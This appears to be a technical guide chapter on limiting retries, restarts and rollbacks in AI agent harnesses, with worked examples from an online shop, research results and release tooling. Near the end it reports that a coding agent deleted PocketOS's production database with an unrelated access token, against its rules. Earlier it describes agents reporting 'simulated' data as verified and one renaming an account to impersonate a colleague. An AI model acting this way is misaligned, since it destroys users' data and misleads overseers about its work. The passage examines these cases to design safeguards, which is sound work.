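Each revision gives the worker another chance to get the change right, but it also gives the evaluator another chance to accept a wrong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limits what retrying can achieve. They had models write at least 200 programs for each exercise in HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems. They used the benchmark's tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were correct. More attempts made it more likely that some program would pass, but did not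 make a passing program more likely to be correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct accepted program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The calculation included no penalty for making an attempt, so the limits come entirely from false acceptances.

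A later paper, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the ceiling. As before, p is the chance that an attempt is right, s is the share of right attempts that the evaluator accepts, and a is the share of all attempts that it accepts. If the loop stops at the first acceptance and allows N independent attempts at a task, then:

chance of ending with correct, accepted work = (ps / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

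The first factor is the trust formula from the discussion of error rates, and it doesn't contain N. The second is the chance that the evaluator accepts anything, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows.

#### Why later acceptances deserve less trust

The formula applies to one task, or to tasks of equal difficulty. When difficulty varies, the share of accepted work that is right falls from round to round, because the easy tasks leave the loop first. Suppose 70% of tasks are easy, with a 95% chance of success on each attempt, and 30% are hard, with a 10% chance. The evaluator accepts 95% of right work and 20% of wrong work. Here is what happens to 1,000 tasks:

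| Round | Tasks entering | Share that are hard | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30% | 660 | 61 | 92% |
| 2 | 279 | 78% | 76 | 40 | 66% |
| 3 | 163 | 97% | 20 | 28 | 41% |
| 4 | 115 | over 99% | 11 | 21 | 35% |

The worker and the evaluator are as good in round three as in round one, but most of what the evaluator accepts in round three is wrong. This would not show in an average over all rounds, because 84% of everything accepted over the four rounds is right.

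In the table, round two produces 1.9 correct acceptances for each false one, and round three produces 0.7. If the harm from a false acceptance equals the benefit of a correct one, the team should stop after two rounds and give the remaining tasks to a person. If the harm is four times the benefit, it should stop after one round. If the harm is half the benefit, rounds three and four are still worthwhile.

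Another option is to check late acceptances more thoroughly, for example by requiring a second evaluator to approve anything accepted in round three. If both evaluators had the same error rates and their misses were unrelated, 77% of the accepted work would be right instead of 41%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.31, as calculated from Song's reviews, about 60% would be right.

Real tasks vary in difficulty in much the same way. Iyengar cites a small Llama model that succeeded in an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts each. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the problems.

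#### What later work adds

Iyengar's data show that the false acceptance rate depends on the worker as well as the evaluator. HumanEval's own tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small, weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to detect. Its passing programs can still be wrong less often than a weaker model's, as Stroebl and colleagues found. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's. A team should therefore measure its false acceptance rate again when it changes the worker, even if the evaluator stays the same.

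Adding judges doesn't always raise the ceiling. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen model judge with a majority vote over nine judge calls. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), and the final results hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight available judges, so voting did not filter them out. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1 to 5 percentage points. Majority voting lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

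The right strictness also depends on how many attempts remain. When an agent had one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task, rejecting patches that a model evaluator scored below 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the evaluator discarded correct patches. Instead of discarding rejected patches, a gate can send them to people for review, if enough people are available.

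False acceptances can also accumulate. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that search for new knowledge, shows that if the false acceptance rate stays fixed, invalid results can enter a system's collection faster than genuine new ones. The invalid results then influence what the system produces next. Similarly, later changes in a codebase can build on a faulty one.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but a worker in a loop gets feedback. Good feedback raises its chance of success, so trust may fall more slowly than in the table. Trust could also fall faster if the worker learns what the evaluator overlooks. The team can find out which happens by recording the round in which the evaluator accepted each change and having people review a sample from each round.

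### When to start afresh

After several failed revisions, the worker's context is full of its own failed ideas. The harness can clear the conversation and give it only the original task. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to calculate when this is worthwhile. They let 18 models attempt the HumanEval exercises, with up to five repairs after the first version, and fitted a curve to the effectiveness of each attempt:

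effectiveness at attempt t = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves after 0.69/λ attempts and falls by 80% after 1.61/λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, which gives 1.5 and 3.5 attempts. Adnan and Kuhn report that most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

Much of the measured decay could mean that the easy exercises were finished, so the curve doesn't prove that the models got worse at debugging. In the example of easy and hard tasks, no task's chance of success ever changes, but the share of tasks entering each round that end in correct, accepted work falls from 66% in round one to 27% in round two and 12% in round three. The second and third rounds are therefore 59% and 82% below the first.

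The comparison of fresh starts is better evidence, because both methods faced the same exercises and had six attempts in total. Adnan and Kuhn restarted the conversation at the point where the curve had fallen by 50% or by 80%:

| Model | Solved without a restart | Restart at 50% decline | Restart at 80% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
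| Mistral | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The weaker models gained most. The small losses for Codestral and Devstral amount to one exercise each, and so do some of the small gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, solved everything within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure. Today's models would do the same, so the study's restart points are out of date.

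On larger tasks, restarting can make success less likely. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents at real software issues to calculate what would have happened if a harness had stopped some attempts after 20,000 tokens and started new ones within the same total budget. Continuing did better in 216 of the 224 combinations tested. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 46.2% of tasks in the main data set, while restarting the least promising half of attempts solved 41.5%.

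A restart throws away what the agent has learned about the code and leaves less budget for the new attempt. Repeated attempts at the same issue also mostly ended the same way. None of the predictors that Srinivasan, Li and colleagues tested could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones on the same issue after 20,000 tokens. But the interruptions came mid-attempt, before any evaluator had rejected the work, so these findings don't directly contradict Adnan and Kuhn, whose restarts followed failed tests on exercises that need no exploration.

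In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) prove that no fixed restart point is best for every kind of task. Restarting after 10 steps is the best policy if attempts either succeed within 10 steps or never do, but an agent that follows it will never finish a task that always takes 11. Restarting helps only when a new attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget. In their small study of 19 issues, an apparent gain of 2.3 points from restarting came from a single failed attempt, and the same policy lowered a second model's score by 42 points.

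Keeping the earlier work may avoid most of the loss. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the share of issues solved rose by 5.2 points to 71.8% when a new attempt could use the edits from the abandoned one, but reached only 66.8% when it restarted without them. A sensible harness would clear the conversation after repeated failures but pass on the latest code and a short list of the requirements it failed.

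The harness should also save every version with its test results, because the last version isn't necessarily the best when the attempts run out. *Termination Lag* (2026) mentions work showing that later edits can destroy a correct fix the agent wrote earlier in the same run.

### Counting bad readings after a release

In a canary release, the harness compares the new version with the old one over the same period. If the shop's payment provider fails, errors rise on both versions, so the comparison shows that the new code did not cause the increase. If the harness only checked the new version's errors against a limit, it would trigger a pointless rollback.

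The canary also has to handle enough traffic. With 5% of the shop's 200 requests a second, it gets 600 requests a minute. If the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 0.5%, the canary averages 0.6 errors a minute at the old rate and 3 at the new one, a difference that chance can easily hide. Over ten minutes the averages are 6 and 30, and the likely error counts at the two rates hardly overlap.

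The documentation for Argo Rollouts, a tool that releases software in steps, includes an example of such a canary. The canary sends 20% of the traffic to the new version, then 40%, 60% and 80%, with ten-minute pauses in between. From the 40% step onward, the tool measures the success rate every five minutes, and a reading below 95% counts as a failure. The example sets a failure limit of 3, which means the tool tolerates three failed readings, according to course notes from KodeKloud. A version that fails every reading would therefore reach its fourth failure about 15 minutes after measurement began, when it would be receiving 60% of the traffic.

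#### A test that can stop at any reading

A harness that checks after every reading needs a rule that stays reliable however many times it is applied. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. After each reading, the test divides the likelihood of all the readings so far if the version is faulty by their likelihood if it is healthy.

Suppose a healthy version fails 1% of its one-minute readings and a faulty version fails 10%. Each failed reading multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.01 = 10. Each good reading multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The team accepts a 1% risk of rolling back a healthy version and a 5% risk of keeping a faulty one. Wald's limits follow from these risks:

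- Roll back when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.05)/0.01 = 95.
- Keep the version when the ratio falls to 0.05/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.05.

| Readings since the release | Ratio after each reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail | 10, 100 | Roll back |
| Fail, pass, fail | 10, 9.1, 91 | Continue measuring |
| Fail, pass, fail, fail | 10, 9.1, 91, 909 | Roll back |
| 32 passes | 0.91, 0.83 and so on, down to 0.047 | Keep the new version |

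Two failures in the first two readings trigger a rollback, but two failures with a success between them are not quite enough. Three failures trigger one if there have been no more than 24 successes. With these figures, the test wrongly rolls back about 0.4% of healthy versions and keeps just under 5% of faulty ones. On average, it takes about 40 readings to clear a healthy version and about 35 to catch a faulty one.

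Waiting for three failures in a row would be far slower. A version that fails 10% of its readings takes an average of 1,110 readings to produce such a run, which is more than 18 hours at one reading a minute. If the harness instead rolled back after three failures in total, with no time limit, it would reverse almost every release within a day, because even a healthy version reaches its third failure after an average of 300 readings.

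Wald's test assumes independent readings, but a two-minute network fault can spoil two readings in a row. The harness can reduce the problem by counting a reading as failed only if the canary did clearly worse than the old version in the same minute. The number of failures required also depends on the assumed failure rates. To detect a version that fails 2% of its readings instead of 1%, the test needs at least seven failures, because each one only doubles the likelihood ratio.

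### What existing tools count

The default limits in common tools count different things. Claude's "outcomes" feature allows 3 iterations by default and 20 at most. Anthropic numbers the first evaluation 0 and adds one for each revision, so three iterations appear to mean an original version and two revisions. *Give the Branch a Fresh Reviewer*, a lesson in Vercel's course on building software with agents, allows two revision cycles before a person takes over, which also makes three versions. But in the lesson's checklist, the loop stops "after two failed attempts", which could mean one version fewer.

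Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, regularly checks whether each running copy of a program still responds. By default, it restarts a copy after three failed checks in a row, but it restarts the same version, so this doesn't reverse any change to the software. Flagger, a canary tool for Kubernetes, counts failed measurements during a release, and a tutorial in its documentation sets the limit at five.

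Amazon's container service, ECS, scales its failure limit with the number of copies of a program that the team wants to run. The default limit is half that number, but at least 3 and at most 200, according to AWS's *How the Amazon ECS deployment circuit breaker detects failures*. ECS's circuit breaker counts copies that fail to start or fail their health checks. AWS's *DeploymentCircuitBreaker* adds that a healthy copy resets the count to zero unless the team chooses otherwise.

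| Tool | What it counts | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude outcomes | Versions that the grader evaluates | 3 by default, at most 20 | The agent stops |
| Vercel's course example | Revisions after a rejection | 2 | A person takes over |
| Kubernetes | Failed checks in a row on one running copy | 3 by default | The copy restarts |
| Argo Rollouts | Failed readings during a canary release | 3 tolerated, in an example | Traffic returns to the old version |
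| Flagger | Failed measurements during a canary release | 5, in a tutorial | Traffic returns to the old version |
| Amazon ECS | Failed copies, in a row by default | Half of all copies, from 3 to 200 | The release fails, with a rollback if the team has enabled it |

Whether the limit applies to failures in a row or to all failures can matter more than the limit itself. Suppose the shop wants 24 copies of its program, so the limit in ECS is 12, and half of the new version's copies crash at startup. ECS replaces each crashed copy until 24 are healthy. By default, each healthy copy resets the crash count, so only 12 crashes in a row would stop the release. The chance of that is below 1%, so the faulty release almost certainly completes. If the count never resets, the 12th crash comes after an average of 24 starts and stops the release. AWS recommends resetting the count for programs that sometimes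 fail at startup before becoming stable.

Good tools also count indeterminate results separately from failures. Argo Rollouts has one limit for failed measurements, another for consecutive errors in taking a measurement, and a third for inconclusive measurements, so a broken monitoring service doesn't count as evidence against the new version. Under Argo Rollouts' *Rollout Specification*, a release that makes no progress for 600 seconds also exceeds its deadline, but the tool abandons it only if the team has turned that option on.

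### Choosing a number

Little of this evidence favors a limit of three failures in particular. Adnan and Kuhn's review of earlier debugging systems offers some support for allowing only a few revisions. One system allowed ten attempts but usually succeeded within three if it succeeded at all. Another gained only 2.4% from 15 more attempts after the fifth. These figures come from older models on short exercises. They also show only when successes become rare, whereas a gate's limit should depend on how many late acceptances are false.

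The history of the ECS limit suggests that vendors choose failure limits by judgment. In 2021, the minimum was 10 failures (AWS, *ECS deployment circuit breaker*). AWS lowered it for small programs in 2024 so that teams would detect bad releases sooner (*Amazon ECS improves deployment monitoring responsiveness for Amazon ECS services*). In 2026, AWS let teams set their own limits because programs differ in how they start and how many failures they can tolerate (*Amazon ECS now supports configurable deployment circuit breaker settings*).

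For revisions, a team can set the limit by comparing correct and false acceptances in each round, as in the example of 1,000 tasks. After a release, it has to weigh the cost of delay against the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the harness checks a new release once a minute for an hour, a broken release fails every check, and the harness rolls back after m failures in a row:

expected cost per release = b × m × D + (1 − b) × A × F

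Here b is the share of releases that are broken, D is the cost of each minute a broken version is in use, and F is the cost of rolling back a sound release. A is the chance that a sound release fails m checks in a row at some point during the hour, so A shrinks quickly as m grows.

In the table, 5% of releases are broken and a false alarm costs $500, mostly in developers' time. A sound release fails 2% of its checks in the first two cases and 10% in the last.

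| Failures in a row before rollback | $50 a minute | $1,000 a minute | $50 a minute, noisy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $336 | $384 | $477 |
| 2 | $16 | **$111** | $204 |
| 3 | **$8** | $150 | $32 |
| 4 | $10 | $200 | **$12** |
| 5 | $13 | $250 | $13 |

Rolling back after three failures is best for an ordinary page of the shop. For the payment page, where a minute of failure costs $1,000, two is better. With the noisy check, four is best, though repairing the check would help more than adjusting the limit because it lowers the minimum cost from $12 to $8. Rolling back after a single failure is expensive in every case, since a sound release is very likely to fail at least one of its 60 checks.

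These figures apply to a completely broken release. Wald's test is more suitable for a release that fails only some of the time, because it may run for hours without three failures in a row. The cost per minute should also include anything a rollback can't undo. If a faulty release charges customers twice, each minute of delay adds refunds that the shop will still owe after the rollback.

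## What a rollback restores and what it cannot

A rollback restores only what somebody recorded beforehand and is able to put back. If an online shop's new release is faulty, the harness can have the old code running again within minutes, but the shop still owes any refunds, and the worker agent may still be working from the mistaken assumption that caused the fault.

A worker can change files and code, its own context, and systems outside the folder where it edits code. These outside systems include the shop's own database as well as its payment provider.

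| State | How the harness saves it | How the harness restores it | What can survive the restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | Takes a snapshot of the project folder | Puts back changed and deleted files and removes new ones | Files that the snapshot skipped |
| The agent's context | Logs every message, tool call and result | Reloads the log up to a chosen point | Wrong assumptions from before that point, and notes in long-term memory |
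| Effects on outside systems | Logs the actions, and backs up the shop's own data | Performs offsetting actions or loads a backup | Sent e-mails, leaked passwords, and whatever people did in response |

### Restoring files and context together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns a worker's files and context to the same moment. The system saves a checkpoint before each decision by the model. It keeps file snapshots in a repository outside the project folder and logs the conversation and tool results. A stuck worker can list the checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files, reloads the conversation up to that point, and adds the note. It takes the results of earlier tool calls from the log instead of running the tools again.

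The restored folder may differ slightly from the original. Snapshots skip files that hold secrets, so if the worker overwrites a password file, the new version stays. They also omit empty folders and most permission settings. If the project's main folder is a version-control repository, the rollback restores its files but leaves commits made after the snapshot in its history.

One test task shows why rolling back can be better than repairing the damage. GPT-5.4 mini had to fix a library that reads astronomical images and then produce a catalogue, leaving six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. It fixed the library, but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. A worker that carried on made new malformed files that didn't match the originals, and met nine of the ten requirements. A worker that started afresh after each failure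 got the original files back every time but lost its repairs to the library, and met eight requirements on the last of its 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the worker returned to the moment before the catalogue run, kept its repairs and met all ten.

The full test had 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. The table shows the share of tasks on which the worker met every requirement.

| Strategy after a rejection | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
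|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start afresh with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, chance could explain AgentRewind's lead over starting afresh (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests). The tasks also suit rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues, who adapted them from five existing benchmarks, attribute part of their difficulty to operations that ordinary tools can't undo. An evaluator also named the first failed requirement after every submission. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, AgentRewind solved 83.1% of tasks, continuing solved 78.7%, and starting afresh solved 70.8%. In a more direct comparison, workers started from 50 identical copies of failed runs. Those that could rewind completed 15, and those that could only continue completed 4.

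A partial restore can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored GPT-5.4's context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for continuing without a restore. The worker's conversation no longer matched the state of the project. Restoring both context and files but leaving out the note gave 51.2%, probably because workers repeated decisions that had already failed.

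### Faults that come back after a restore

A worker restored to an earlier point with the same instructions and knowledge is likely to make the same decision again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would make a restore fail. They traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, each to the earliest fault behind the failure. In 35 runs, returning the agents to just before that fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread into shared state that a local restore doesn't reach.

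In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 19 they acknowledged it and carried on, as when a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 41 no agent mentioned it. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but only four responses removed part of the faulty state and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

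Every run in the sample had failed, so successful recoveries would mostly be missing from it, and these figures don't show that recovery never works. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and nobody reran the agents to test whether a restore would have helped. In 59% of the 88 runs with a human-labelled decisive error, the step Claude chose as the original fault was within one step of that error.

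AgentRewind's results are consistent with this, since its rolled-back workers received a note about the failure and the evaluator's feedback. In the shop example, a worker that takes "newest first" to mean most recently changed would write the same query again after a plain restore, so the harness should add the failed requirement and the evaluator's evidence to the restored conversation. If the task description itself is wrong, somebody has to correct it before the worker resumes.

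Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and restoring a conversation does not change those notes. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving that state than on governing or recovering it. If the shop's worker has saved its misreading of "newest" for future tasks, it will repeat the error in the next task. A harness that records which run wrote each note can remove a failed run's notes along with its code.

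### A deleted column

Zhuang and colleagues mention deleting a database column as a routine operation that the tool that performs it can't undo. Suppose the shop stores the time of each order as text in a column called `placed_on`, with the customer's time zone. An order from Tokyo might read "2026-03-03 08:30 +09:00". This text doesn't sort correctly across time zones, so the worker adds a `placed_at` column that holds the time in UTC, the international reference time. It converts the existing orders, makes the pages sort orders by the new column and deletes the old one. The orders appear in the right sequence, the load test passes, and the harness releases the change at 15:00.

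At 20:00 the program that calculates return deadlines fails, because it needs the customer's local date. The harness restores the old code, but then the order list fails too, because the old code reads a column that no longer exists. Adding the column again only creates an empty one. The team can't work out the missing values from `placed_at`, because it lists the Tokyo order as 23:30 on 2 March and doesn't show that it was already 3 March for the customer.

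The shop's last backup dates from 02:00. Loading it over the live database would erase every order placed since then, although the customers have already paid. The team can instead load the backup into a separate database and copy the old column across. If the database also keeps a log of every change, the team can replay the log up to just before 15:00. With 50 orders an hour, this is what each method saves:

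| Orders placed | Backup only | Backup and change log | Old column kept in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 02:00 | recovered | recovered | intact |
| 02:00 to 15:00 (650 orders) | lost | recovered | intact |
| 15:00 to 20:00 (250 orders) | never recorded | never recorded | intact |

No backup can supply the local times of the last 250 orders, because the new code never stored them. The worker could have avoided the whole problem by dividing the change into stages and releasing each one separately:

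| Stage | Change | Effect of going back to the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add `placed_at` and write both columns for new orders | No data lost |
| 2 | Fill in `placed_at` for old orders and compare it with `placed_on` | No data lost |
| 3 | Sort pages by `placed_at`, but keep writing both columns | The old code finds a complete `placed_on` column |
| 4 | Stop writing `placed_on` | Orders placed during this stage have no local time |
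| 5 | Save a copy of `placed_on` elsewhere, then delete the column | The team has to load the copy |

The team should stay at stage 3 until every program that might use the column has run at least once, including monthly reports. The database can log which programs still read `placed_on`, and the team would have found the return-deadline program in that log before any data was at risk. Staging takes five releases instead of one, and for a while the shop has to keep two columns consistent. The extra work is worthwhile for data the shop can't recreate, but excessive for a column that a program can recalculate.

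### Offsetting actions and sagas

Restoring an agent's own state does not undo its actions elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. A restored agent might have asked the right person, but the account would have kept the wrong name until somebody changed it back.

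An action is reversible if the team can restore the exact previous state. It is compensable if a new action can offset its effect, as a refund offsets a payment. If neither is possible, the action is irreversible.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the worker's copy | Reversible | The snapshot contains the old file |
| Change a product description | Reversible | The database log contains the old text |
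| Charge a card | Compensable | The shop can refund the money, though it may still owe a card fee |
| Reserve the last lamp in stock | Compensable | The shop can release it, though another customer may have gone elsewhere |
| Send an e-mail | Irreversible | A correction may arrive after the reader has acted |
| Delete the only copy of some data | Irreversible | There is nothing left to restore |

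Whether an action is reversible depends on the system as much as on the action. A deletion that takes effect after 48 hours can be cancelled until then, as can an e-mail that waits ten minutes in a queue before it is sent. Teams can often make an action safer by adding such a delay, and they should require advance approval for actions that remain irreversible.

A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all. This becomes impractical when the work takes a long time or involves several companies' systems. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga, which divides the work into steps that each take effect immediately and pairs every step with another that offsets it. If a step fails, the program runs the offsetting steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

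Suppose an agent at the shop exchanges a faulty lamp for a dearer one:

| Step | Offsetting step |
|---|---|
| Reserve the new lamp | Release the lamp |
| Charge the $15 difference | Refund $15 |
| Book a courier | Cancel the courier |
| E-mail the collection time to the customer | None |

If the courier booking fails, the agent refunds the $15 and then releases the lamp. If it released the lamp first and the refund then failed, the customer would be paying extra for a lamp that somebody else might already have bought. The agent sends the e-mail last because no later action can offset it.

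#### Building the undo list from a log

A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it goes, so the list of offsetting steps has to come from a record of what the agent did. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then tries to find another tool for the job. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log, runs the offsetting tool for each completed call, and reports the result to the agent.

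Developers can specify the pairs, such as `book_flight` and `cancel_flight`, in the agent's settings or in each tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find them. RAC also needs the right inputs, such as the booking reference that the original call returned.

On three sets of customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs and a plain agent in 45% to 90%. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the task and its offsetting steps in advance, did about as well as RAC. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while a plain agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs.

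Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. Still, the failures with the stronger model are a reason not to treat RAC as a guarantee. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucination caused these failures. The cause remains uncertain because RAC let a language model choose the offsetting tools in these runs, and they report no group-booking runs with pairs chosen by hand.

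RAC also treats any tool without a known offsetting tool as having no side effects. This is correct for a tool that prints text, but not for one that sends e-mail or deletes data. After such a call, RAC could report a complete rollback when part of the damage remains. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because stopping at every tool without a known offsetting tool would interrupt harmless work. A safer option is for developers to label each tool once as read-only, compensable or irreversible, and for the harness to treat any unlabelled tool as irreversible.

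STRATUS, a 2025 multi-agent system for cloud operations, undoes changes that leave the system it manages in a worse state. This suits settings with a known previous value, such as the number of running copies of a program. A team that adopts the same rule has to define "worse" broadly, since a change can delete customer records without raising the error rate. It also has to keep other programs from altering the same settings before the undo, which may otherwise overwrite their changes.

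### Why a resumed agent may pay twice

Suppose an agent refunds $40 for a broken lamp. The payment provider sends the money, but the harness crashes before it saves the provider's reply. The latest checkpoint dates from before the refund, so the resumed agent has no record of it and pays again.

Ordinary programs prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. The provider stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of making another payment. This works because an ordinary program resends the same request with the same key.

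An agent writes a new request each time it retries. Wang and colleagues point out that the new request may differ from the original in content and form, so a key derived from the original may not match. The shop's agent might write "lamp arrived broken" as the reason on one attempt and "refund for damaged lamp" on the next. If software calculates the key from the text, the provider receives two different keys and pays the refund twice, for a total of $80.

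The harness should therefore assign the key itself before the first attempt and attach it to every retry. A key such as "order 1042, item 3, refund 1" identifies the refund however the agent words the request. The order number alone would also block a legitimate refund for another item in the order. The harness has to keep these keys in a record that a rollback doesn't touch, because restoring the checkpoint would otherwise erase the evidence of the refund. If the record shows an action without a result after a crash, the harness should check with the provider whether the action went through before the agent continues.

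The recovery systems described above solve only part of this problem. AgentRewind doesn't repeat calls from before the checkpoint, because it reads their results from the log. But it doesn't undo a refund that the worker sent after the checkpoint, and the restored worker will have no record of it unless its note mentions it. Similarly, if a payment went through but the confirmation was lost, RAC's automatic retries could charge the customer again unless the provider recognises the repeated request.

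### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token from an unrelated file to delete the volume with a single request, and the volume turned out to hold the production data.

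PocketOS and Railway give different accounts of the token and the backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* before the data was recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the recovery.

| | Crane (PocketOS) | Abdelwahab (Railway) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | PocketOS created it to manage web domains, and Railway gave no warning that it could delete data. Railway's tokens can't be restricted. | It had access to the whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious. |
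| Backups | Railway stored them on the same volume, so they disappeared with it. The newest usable copy was three months old. | The deletion made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. |

Both agree that the token had more access than its work required and could delete the database. Crane was wrong that Railway offered no narrower tokens, but his complaint has some merit. Abdelwahab describes account, workspace and project tokens, which limit where they can be used, but he mentions no limit on what they can do there. A project token might still have been able to delete that project's data.

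Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion "cascaded" from the volume, and that Railway now delays deleting backups as well. This suggests that PocketOS's backups were at least marked for deletion along with the data. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and quoted Crane's announcement of 27 April. Until then PocketOS had to run on the copy from three months earlier. Restoring that copy had not changed any outside system, so customers who had signed up since it was made were still paying through the payment company Stripe but had no account in the restored database. Crane spent a day helping rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

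News reports gave much attention to the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules did exist, and one that prohibited destructive commands the user hadn't requested failed to prevent the deletion. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted them immediately. The same delay in the API would have made the deletion harmless, and Railway has since added it.

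### Keeping copies out of reach and rehearsing restores

PocketOS's agent found the token without being given it. A worker can therefore use any credential on the machines it can read, even if its task doesn't require it. If any of those credentials can delete both the data and the backups, a single mistake can destroy both.

The shop should keep its backups in a separate account whose credentials never appear on the worker's machine. The database server can have permission to add new backups but not to delete or overwrite old ones. Deletions should take effect only after a waiting period that the worker can't shorten and that is longer than the shop usually takes to notice a loss. A 48-hour delay is enough when the whole database disappears, but too short when the loss is a column that only a monthly report uses.

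Checkpoints also need protection from the worker. AgentRewind stores its snapshots outside the project folder, which protects them from ordinary edits, but a worker that can run commands anywhere on the machine could still delete them. The harness should store them under a separate user account or on another machine.

A stored copy is useful only if the team can restore it in time. According to AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, teams that never rehearse a rollback discover during their first real incident that stored versions are broken, permissions are missing, or an old prompt no longer works with the current tools. AWS recommends that teams rehearse rollback for prompts, tools and models as well as for code. At the highest of its five maturity levels, teams test rollback every quarter in game days, which are planned exercises with simulated failures.

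To rehearse, the shop's team would load the latest backup into an empty database, start the released version on it, and check that the orders are complete. The team should time the rehearsal, because copying 400 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes 67 minutes before any checks. A shop that expected to be running again in 15 minutes needs another method, such as a second database kept up to date.

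The harness can also test the rollback of each change before release. It installs the new version on a disposable copy of the shop, places some orders, returns to the old version, and runs that version's tests on the data the new one left. This takes a few minutes and gives a pass or fail result. The change that deleted `placed_on` would have failed this test while the column still existed in the live database.

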